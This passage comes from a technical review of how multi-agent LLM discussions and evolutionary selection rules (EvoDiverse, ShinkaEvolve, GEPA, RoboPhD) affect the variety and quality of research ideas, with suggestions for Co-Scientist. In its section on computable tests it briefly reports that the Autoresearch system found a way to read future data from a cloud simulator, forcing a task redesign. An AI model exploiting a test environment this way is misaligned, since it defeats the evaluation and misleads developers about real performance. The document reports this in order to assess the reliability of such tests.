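Within a single discussion, the ideas became more varied, spreading further apart around a centre that moved less from round to round. Chen and colleagues distinguish this variety within a discussion from the lack of variety across discussions, and the two can easily occur together.

Suppose all 50 discussions of liver fibrosis start with blocking TGF-β and by the fourth round have also covered drug delivery, the immune system and the gut. Each discussion has expanded from one idea to four, but if every writer combines the same four, the pool contains 50 versions of one proposal. If each discussion had instead stayed on a different idea, none would have expanded, but the pool would contain 50 different ideas.

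Combining ideas can make proposals more alike even if no agent defers to another. Suppose a field has ten plausible mechanisms. Two researchers who each pick one at random will choose the same one 10% of the time. If two teams each combine three mechanisms picked at random, their proposals may well be richer, but they will share at least one mechanism 71% of the time.

The study leaves open whether discussion narrows the pool of proposals compared with no discussion. The team wrote prompts for a solitary researcher who reflects for four rounds and then writes a proposal, but the paper gives no variety score for that researcher alongside the groups' scores. Its main comparisons are between different kinds of groups, so "collapse" is a strong word for what they show.

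### Three base models in one discussion

Agents with different personas can still think alike if they share a base model. Chen and colleagues therefore used a different model for each of the three agents in a group (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4). In a first experiment on five topics, the mixture raised the interdisciplinary group's Vendi Score from 2.20 to 2.94 and the leader-led group's from 2.29 to 2.62. The student group's score fell from 2.76 to 2.64. The team infers that mixing models helps only where authority would otherwise suppress variety.

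A second experiment contradicts the last part. Mixed student groups held 50 discussions on each of the 20 topics and scored 3.40, compared with 2.76 for students on DeepSeek-V3 alone. They scored higher in 19 topics. This experiment deserves more weight because both kinds of group covered the same topics and produced the same number of proposals. In the first experiment, the mixed groups covered only five topics with 25 proposals each, while the unmixed groups covered 20 topics with 50 each. Smaller samples tend to have lower Vendi Scores, so the first experiment probably understated the benefit of mixing.

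In the student groups, the first student writes the final proposal, and DeepSeek-V3 was the first student. If the team kept to that arrangement, DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the proposals, and the extra variety seems to have come from what the other two models contributed to the discussion rather than from differences in writing style.

The improvement of about 0.65 is similar in size to the gain Bisht and colleagues found when they took hypotheses from ten models instead of one. Three senior personas on DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 3.45 at a temperature of 1.0, so the improvement doesn't require mixing models.

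### Studies in which more agents helped

Much of the enthusiasm for agent discussions comes from studies of proposal quality. *Beyond Brainstorming* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is by largely the same team as the diversity study and used the same base model, number of topics and discussion length. Groups of agents clearly outperformed a single agent that reflected on its own ideas, especially in strategic vision and in how well the proposals integrated different perspectives, but teams without senior expertise did no better than one competent agent.

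The two studies' findings are compatible. Senior expertise improved the average proposal in the 2025 study, while in the other, the students scored worst on quality but had the most varied pool. A designer would choose experts after reading only the 2025 results, but would prefer students if the pooled variety scores were the only evidence. Language models produced most of the quality scores in both studies. People rated only the solitary agent's proposals in the 2025 study, so its evidence that groups do better depends on the automated judges.

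Earlier, well-known evidence for using teams of agents comes from VirSci, which Su, Chen and colleagues presented in *Many Heads Are Better Than One* (2024). They built its agents from the publication records of real scientists. A leader invites collaborators, and the team agrees on a topic and proposes ideas. The team keeps the three ideas in which the agents are most confident, votes for the most novel and develops it into an abstract. Ten PhD students rated the novelty of VirSci's abstracts at 5.24 out of 10, compared with 4.94 for the first AI Scientist, when both systems used GPT-4o.

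To compare different teams, Su and colleagues used a formula for overall novelty:

$$ON = \frac{HD \times CI}{CD}$$

HD is the abstract's distance from the most similar older papers, CD is its distance from the most similar newer ones, and CI is how often those newer papers are cited. An abstract scores well if it differs from past work and resembles later work that became influential. Teams of eight with five turns of discussion scored highest, and teams did best when about half their members had not worked together before.

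The formula doesn't compare one team's abstract with another's, so it can reward convergence. If every team proposed the same topic just before it became fashionable, all their abstracts would resemble recent, highly cited papers and score well.

The best number of turns is also uncertain. Teams of four scored 1.75 after one turn, 0.90 after two, 2.36 after three, 2.00 after four and 3.40 after five. Each score is an average of 20 runs, but they still vary too erratically to identify a precise optimum. The formula's scores correlated at 0.52 with human ratings of novelty, which is respectable but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

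A third study is the most direct challenge because it did measure variety. In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini propose ideas, criticise them and revise them. They ran ten versions of this process on the seven topics from the Stanford experiment, collecting 100 ideas per topic from each version. They measured the share of ideas that were not duplicates, using a similarity threshold of 0.8.

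| Process | Share of ideas that are not duplicates |
|---|---|
| No criticism | 69% |
| One round of self-criticism | 77% |
| Three parallel critics | 80% |
| Four parallel critics | 79% |
| Three rounds of criticism and revision | 85% |
| Four rounds of criticism and revision | 86% |
| Specialist persona for the critic | 76% |
| Specialist persona for the proposer | 81% |

The ideas in each pool came from 20 separate runs, so Ueda and colleagues measured variety across runs, as Chen and colleagues did. In the study by Ueda and colleagues, more interaction went with more variety. The two studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. Ueda and colleagues compared criticism with no criticism, while the main results from Chen and colleagues compare one form of discussion with another.

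The task probably matters more. In the experiment by Ueda and colleagues, a critic responds to an idea and the proposer revises it, so it stays basically the same idea and the agents don't have to merge three views into one proposal. Each run also starts from a different random selection of papers. The proposer's specialist knowledge affected the share of duplicates, while the critic's had almost no effect, which suggests that variety depends mostly on who comes up with the idea.

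The measure may overstate how much variety repeated revision adds. An idea usually gains detail each time an agent revises it, and two versions of the same idea with different details can fall below the 0.8 threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar problem with prompts that increased the spread of embeddings much more than the number of ideas. Nobody checked by hand whether the 17-percentage-point increase from no criticism to four rounds of criticism reflected different ideas.

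The two studies of variety both found that larger groups produced slightly more varied ideas, though the papers describe their results in very different terms. Going from one critic to four raised the share of distinct ideas from 77% to 79%, and going from three discussants to seven raised the Vendi Score by 7%.

### What carries over to Co-Scientist

Each of Co-Scientist's simulated debates ends in a single proposal, as these discussions do, and all of the debates share a base model. If the system only ran 50 debates and collected the results, the study by Chen and colleagues would be a reasonable guide to what might happen, though its topics were all in machine learning. Chen's team found less variety in physics and policy to begin with and doesn't claim that its results apply to those fields.

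But debate is only one of the ways Co-Scientist writes hypotheses, and the system keeps all of them in a shared pool. It can remove duplicates, group similar hypotheses and prompt an agent to look for areas that the pool doesn't cover. In the experiment, the agents in the fiftieth discussion couldn't see the proposals from the first 49. They could search the literature, as Co-Scientist can, so that is not a major difference.

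The finding about leaders may apply more to the Meta-review agent's shared feedback than to the debates. If Co-Scientist's other agents follow that feedback as closely as the collaborators followed their leader, it could make many hypotheses more alike.

A system with a shared pool can also leave the discussions alone and correct for repetition afterwards, which Chen and colleagues didn't test. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, tried this kind of correction on research directions for 95 AI researchers. A language model wrote several directions for each person and scored how well they fitted. The system then chose one per person, penalizing directions that resembled those it had already chosen for others. Compared with taking everyone's best-fitting direction, this lowered the average similarity between a direction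 and the one most like it from 0.663 to 0.608, and kept 99.9% of the fit score.

The drop in similarity is modest, and some drop was inevitable because the rule penalises the same similarity that the test measures. The negligible loss of fit is more informative, because it suggests that the model's second or third choice for a researcher was often about as suitable as its first. If so, a system could avoid many repeats with almost no loss of quality, at least as a language model judges it.

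## Selection rules designed to keep different candidates alive

Xu and colleagues penalised similar research directions once, when choosing from a finished list. A system that builds on its own best candidates selects throughout a run, and each selection affects what it can propose next. Several evolutionary systems therefore have rules that keep some candidates a plain ranking would drop. There is fairly good evidence that these rules improve the best result, but only the first of the four main studies below also measured variety.

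### Two pools at different temperatures

Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* that scientists need several good hypotheses because early tests are unreliable and the leading one may fail later. Their system, EvoDiverse, adapts parallel tempering, a method physicists use to stop a simulation from getting stuck in one arrangement. EvoDiverse runs two evolutionary searches side by side. The "cold" search strongly favours high-scoring candidates, while the "hot" search gives weaker ones a better chance of surviving.

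In the experiment on molecules, each pool holds 120 candidates and a round has up to four steps:

1. **Choose parents.** Each pool picks molecules with probability roughly proportional to their scores.
2. **Write offspring.** A language model reads two parents and their scores and proposes a new molecule. The cold pool's prompt asks for a higher score, and the hot pool's prompt also asks for novelty. Each pool produces 70 offspring.
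3. **Choose survivors.** Each pool keeps its three best molecules and fills the other places at random, with probability proportional to s^β. Here s is the score and β is 0.8 in the cold pool and 0.2 in the hot one.
4. **Swap.** Every five rounds, the system pairs random molecules from the two pools and decides whether each pair should trade places.

Suppose one molecule scores 0.8 and another 0.2. On any one draw, the cold pool is about three times as likely to keep the stronger molecule as the weaker one, while the hot pool is only 1.3 times as likely to do so.

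Simply exchanging molecules would defeat the purpose. Weak newcomers would soon disappear from the cold pool, and strong ones would take over the hot pool. EvoDiverse therefore accepts a swap with probability

$$A = \min\left(1,\; e^{-\xi(\beta_{cold} - \beta_{hot})(h_{hot} - h_{cold})}\right)$$

where h = ln(1 − s), so better molecules have a lower h. The system adjusts the factor ξ during the run so that about 30% to 40% of proposed swaps go through. If the hot pool's molecule is better, the swap always happens. If it scores 0.5 and the cold pool's molecule scores 0.7, the chance is 46% at the starting value of ξ, 2.5. The cold pool can thus refine promising finds from the hot pool, which keeps most of its own character.

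### Results on molecules, equations and circles

DeepSeek-V3.2 generated molecules meant to block one of two enzymes, JNK3 or GSK3β. A trained model predicted how well each molecule would block its target, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each method could use up to 10,000 of these predictions. The table gives the average score of the ten best molecules, skipping any too similar to those already picked.

| Method | JNK3 | GSK3β |
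|---|---|---|
| One cold pool | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Two cold pools with no contact | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| One hot pool | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| EvoDiverse | 0.74 | 0.82 |

EvoDiverse did best on JNK3 but not on GSK3β. Each method had only three runs, and EvoDiverse's lead over the two separate pools on JNK3 could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Without the filter, its ten best molecules had the highest average for both enzymes, at 0.82 and 0.92.

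The evidence on variety is also mixed. EvoDiverse ended with about 90 molecules that passed the similarity filter, and the single cold pool with about 50. But EvoDiverse holds 240 molecules in total and the single pool holds 120, so the larger population could explain the difference if the count covers both of EvoDiverse's pools. The filtered top tens were about equally varied under every method, partly because the filter requires variety.

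The request for novelty in the hot pool's prompt seems to have contributed little. When both pools used the cold pool's prompt, EvoDiverse scored 0.73 on JNK3 and 0.89 on GSK3β, about as well as or better than with separate prompts. Meta's researchers likewise found that removing the prompts that encouraged variety barely hurt their results.

The results on equations are stronger. A language model proposes the form of an equation to describe some data, and a program fits the constants and measures the error. Each method could test 1,000 candidates. A problem counts as solved if the best equation's predictions are within 10% of the true values at nearly every test point. The table compares EvoDiverse with the better of two baselines (a single hot pool and two separate pools). Variety is the mean pairwise cosine distance between the programs that express the equations.

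| Field | Variety, better baseline | Variety, EvoDiverse | Solved, better baseline | Solved, EvoDiverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.294 | 0.305 | 30% | 41% |
| Biology | 0.257 | 0.290 | 10% | 21% |
| Chemistry | 0.265 | 0.284 | 59% | 62% |
| Materials | 0.215 | 0.223 | 70% | 80% |

Variety rose by only 4% to 13%, but the share of problems solved rose considerably in three of the four fields. In physics, with DeepSeek-V3.2, EvoDiverse solved 42% of the problems with its swap rule, 35% when it accepted every swap and 33% when two pools had no contact. This is good evidence that a rule for keeping weaker candidates can lead to better final answers. Variety was measured with embeddings, so the small increase doesn't show how many more kinds of equation the system considered.

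The algorithm task was to write a program that fits 26 circles into a square without overlap and maximizes the sum of their radii.

| Method | Best sum of radii | Variety of words and symbols | Variety of code embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool | 2.499 | 0.61 | 1.20 |
| Two pools with frequent migration | 2.425 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Two pools with no contact | 2.411 | 0.76 | 1.27 |
| EvoDiverse | 2.546 | 0.78 | 1.10 |

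EvoDiverse found the best packing. Its programs ranked first for variety when measured by their words and symbols, but third when measured by their embeddings. The pools with frequent migration were the least varied on both measures because regular exchange had made them almost identical.

Wang, Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the search into more pools leaves fewer tests for each when the total is fixed. Adding a third pool raised the share of physics problems solved only from 41.6% to 42.1%.

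### ShinkaEvolve: islands, rejection and neglected parents

Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve found a much better packing of the same 26 circles after testing about 150 programs. Its sum was 2.63598, slightly higher than the 2.63586 of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes three mechanisms that keep the system's programs from becoming too similar.

It divides the programs into subpopulations called islands, which start from the same program and evolve separately. To choose a parent, the system first picks an island at random, so a lower-scoring island is as likely to supply the parent as the highest-scoring one. Programs can occasionally migrate between islands, but the best one on each island must stay. In the circle-packing run, the team used two islands and set the migration rate to zero.

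The system also rejects near-copies before testing them, to save computation. It compares a new program's embedding with those of programs on the same island. If the highest cosine similarity is above 0.95, a language model decides whether the new program is meaningfully different.

The third mechanism is the choice of parents. A program with score F and N offspring has the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(F - F_{med})}} \times \frac{1}{1 + N}$$

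where F_med is the island's median score and λ, usually 10, controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. Take a program that scores 0.2 above the median and already has nine offspring. Its weight is 0.88/10, or about 0.09. A program at the median with no offspring has a weight of 0.5, so the system is almost six times as likely to pick it.

Because the rule counts each program's own offspring, a new variant of the leader starts at zero and gets the same bonus as a neglected program from another family. A large family can therefore keep being selected through its newest members. Rejecting near-copies limits this problem, but variants that differ more still get through.

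Lange and colleagues removed or replaced several parts of the system on the circle-packing task:

| Change | Effect on the best packing |
|---|---|
| Always extend the best program | Rapid early progress, then a plateau |
| Always return to the starting program | Worst of the parent rules |
| Accept near-copies | Clearly worse |
| Reject by embedding alone, without the language-model judge | Slightly worse |
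| Use a fixed mix of language models instead of favouring the successful ones | Worse |

The experiments didn't include a version of the system without islands, so the results don't show how much separate subpopulations add. They also tracked the best score but not the variety of the programs. Rejection may help mostly by avoiding wasted evaluations of copies, which would be useful even if the search never reached a new type of solution.

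On ten programming contests, ShinkaEvolve improved existing solutions by about 2.3% on average, but Lange and colleagues found that its changes stayed close to the original algorithms. The team had switched off similarity rejection for these runs but left islands and parent sampling on, and evidently those two weren't enough to produce very different algorithms.

The prompt and the formulation of the problem can matter more than the selection rule. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* reports that ShinkaEvolve reached its best packing in three out of three runs with Sakana's default prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three without the hints. Independent sampling from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no selection of parents, reached 2.632, well above EvoDiverse's 2.546, though the base models and budgets differ. On another problem, both simple and elaborate methods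 lowered a mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem, all the methods reached 0.3482.

### How Pareto selection keeps a specialist

A plain ranking gives each candidate one overall score. GEPA, a system for improving the prompts of language-model programs, instead looks at which candidate does best on each task. Suppose it has three candidates and two tasks:

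| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| B | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| C | 20 | 90 | 55 |

A ranking by average with room for two candidates keeps A and B and drops C. GEPA instead chooses parents from the candidates that lead a task. A leads task 1 and C leads task 2, so each has a 50% chance of being the next parent. B can't become a parent because A beats it on both tasks. Later candidates can therefore still build on whatever C does well on task 2. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), a study of how such systems evolve, similarly describes the rule as a way to preserve access to specialists.

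Pareto selection is named after the Pareto frontier. A candidate is on the frontier unless another candidate scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. GEPA's rule is narrower because a parent must also have the top score on at least one task. If B had scored 75 and 85, it would be on the frontier and have the highest average, but it couldn't be a parent because it wouldn't have the top score on either task. This is less of a problem with a hundred tasks marked right or wrong, since a good all-rounder will tie for first place on many of them.

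Candidates that can't be parents remain in the pool. According to *AdaGEPA* (2026), GEPA's final output is the candidate with the highest average score. The all-rounder B could therefore be the final output, while C is used only to produce new candidates.

In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared selection rules while keeping the rest of the system the same. Over four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, Pareto selection raised the average score by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for always extending the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping the top four. This strongly supports Pareto selection on these tasks. Keeping several candidates wasn't enough by itself to match this gain, probably because the top four by average score can all have the same strengths.

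### Three systems with the same starting program

*RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) compared GEPA with two other systems. On each benchmark, all three started from the same program and had a budget of 1,500 evaluations, each a run of one candidate on one example. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the revisions.

RoboPhD runs an Elo tournament. In each round, three programs attempt the same 20 examples, and their scores decide the three pairwise matches. The next round includes the winner, a newly written program, and one picked at random from the two highest-rated others. A new program that gives exactly the same results as a competitor loses 200 rating points, which effectively removes it.

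Matches based on twenty examples are noisy. If three programs have true accuracies of 70%, 69% and 68%, the best one comes first in only 45% of rounds, compared with 33% by chance. Borthwick and colleagues accept this noise so that they can run about 21 rounds of new programs. GEPA tests promising candidates on a separate validation set, so it can fully evaluate only about 13 within the budget. Autoresearch, the greedy program, also uses part of its budget on a validation set.

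The comparison included a two-program version of RoboPhD in which a champion faces one challenger at a time. This version is close to greedy search but keeps RoboPhD's other features.

| Benchmark | Start | RoboPhD | RoboPhD, two programs | Autoresearch | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, visual puzzles (% correct) | 27.8 | 65.8 | 67.0 | 54.2 | 58.5 |
| Can't Be Late, cloud scheduling (cost, lower is better) | 96.5 | 90.7 | 88.7 | 87.6 | 89.3 |
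| Text2SQL, database queries (% correct) | 52.2 | 64.5 | 62.1 | 60.7 | 60.4 |
| DocFinQA, financial questions (% correct) | 17.7 | 50.4 | 47.9 | 48.2 | 40.0 |

RoboPhD beat both GEPA and Autoresearch on three benchmarks. Autoresearch won on cloud scheduling, where its solution needed fewer than 90 lines of code and small adjustments may have been enough.

These results are weak evidence about whether keeping several candidates helps. The two-program version did better than the full tournament on two benchmarks and worse on the other two, and its lead on ARC-AGI was about five puzzles out of 400. Much of RoboPhD's advantage comes from other features, such as Deep Focus, which tests each new program on earlier examples and lets the model revise it before it competes. Without this step, RoboPhD's score on DocFinQA fell from 50.4% to 41.2%, below Autoresearch's score.

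The comparison also put GEPA at a disadvantage, because it received only three examples at a time and used Claude without tools, while the other systems could edit files and run code. Agrawal and colleagues' test is therefore better evidence about Pareto selection itself, although it used a weaker model. Borthwick and colleagues say RoboPhD has diversity mechanisms but don't measure how much its programs differed from one another.

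### What a hypothesis tournament could borrow

All these systems score candidates with a computable test. They run a program, measure an equation's error, check answers against a key or apply a trained predictor. Lange and colleagues say that ShinkaEvolve works only for problems with a well-defined numerical objective. A low score usually means that a candidate doesn't work, but the tests aren't foolproof. During development, Autoresearch found a way to read future data from the cloud simulator, and Borthwick and colleagues had to redesign the task.

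The score of a biological hypothesis usually comes from a language model's judgment. Repeated comparisons can average out random errors in that judgment, but not a consistent bias toward familiar mechanisms. Kong and colleagues find that AI systems are most capable on structured tasks whose results can be checked externally, and much less capable where research calls for scientific judgment. A rule that protects low-rated hypotheses could therefore be more useful in a tournament like Co-Scientist's than in circle packing, because the low ratings are less reliable. But it will also protect more bad ideas, which are expensive to rule out in a laboratory.

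The simplest addition to Co-Scientist would be a quota for each cluster, because the system already groups similar hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory can test four hypotheses about liver fibrosis, and the four that the judge ranks highest are all ways to block TGF-β, each with a 30% chance of success. A quota would replace two of them with hypotheses from two other clusters, each with a 20% chance.

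| Shortlist | Expected successes | Chance of at least one, if TGF-β variants succeed or fail together | Chance of at least one, if all are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four TGF-β variants | 1.2 | 30% | 76% |
| Two TGF-β variants and two others | 1.0 | 55% | 69% |

The quota nearly doubles the chance of at least one success if the variants depend on the same assumption, but slightly reduces that chance if they fail for separate reasons. In both cases, it lowers the expected number of successes. The result also depends on the clustering, because an idea that the system splits across several clusters gets several places.

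ShinkaEvolve's parent rule would be almost as easy to adopt, since it needs only a count of how often the Evolution agent has worked on each hypothesis. Counting by cluster would work better than counting by hypothesis, for the reason given above. The agent would then work on the gut hypothesis even after a run of TGF-β variants. The drawback is that it would also spend time improving hypotheses that the judge rates as mediocre, in some cases correctly.

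Rejecting similar hypotheses needs more care than rejecting similar code. "Block this protein" and "activate this protein" can have nearly identical embeddings but call for opposite treatments. Using a language model to judge close cases added little in ShinkaEvolve, but it could be worthwhile here. Rejecting similar hypotheses also doesn't guarantee breadth. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) found that removing duplicates during a search increased the number of unique hypotheses, but notes that this number alone doesn't capture how much they differ in meaning.

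Separate subpopulations, or islands, would stop a strong cluster of hypotheses from crowding out the others during a run. But with a budget of 200 hypotheses, five islands would get only 40 each, and the system would need matches between islands at the end to make their ratings comparable. Running each island on a different base model might help only a little, because different models produced similar hypotheses in the test by Bisht and colleagues.

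EvoDiverse's hot and cold pools would be harder to transfer to a hypothesis tournament because the swap rule is sensitive to the scale of the scores. The system solved 25% of one set of biology problems when it compared the logarithms of the errors, and 4% when it compared the errors directly. In a tournament, the same gap in Elo ratings could mean different things at different points in a run.

Pareto selection would need several scores for each hypothesis. These could be plausibility, novelty and testability, but a model that rates a hypothesis highly on one may rate it highly on all three. Scoring hypotheses on how well they explain individual published observations would be closer to GEPA's scoring on separate tasks. Co-Scientist already checks whether a hypothesis explains particular findings, so a hypothesis that best explained one puzzling result could remain a parent despite a low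 overall rating. Checking 100 hypotheses against 20 observations would take 2,000 reviews. Each extra observation also gives weak hypotheses another chance to rank first by luck, and if nearly every hypothesis ranks first on at least one observation, the rule removes almost none of them.
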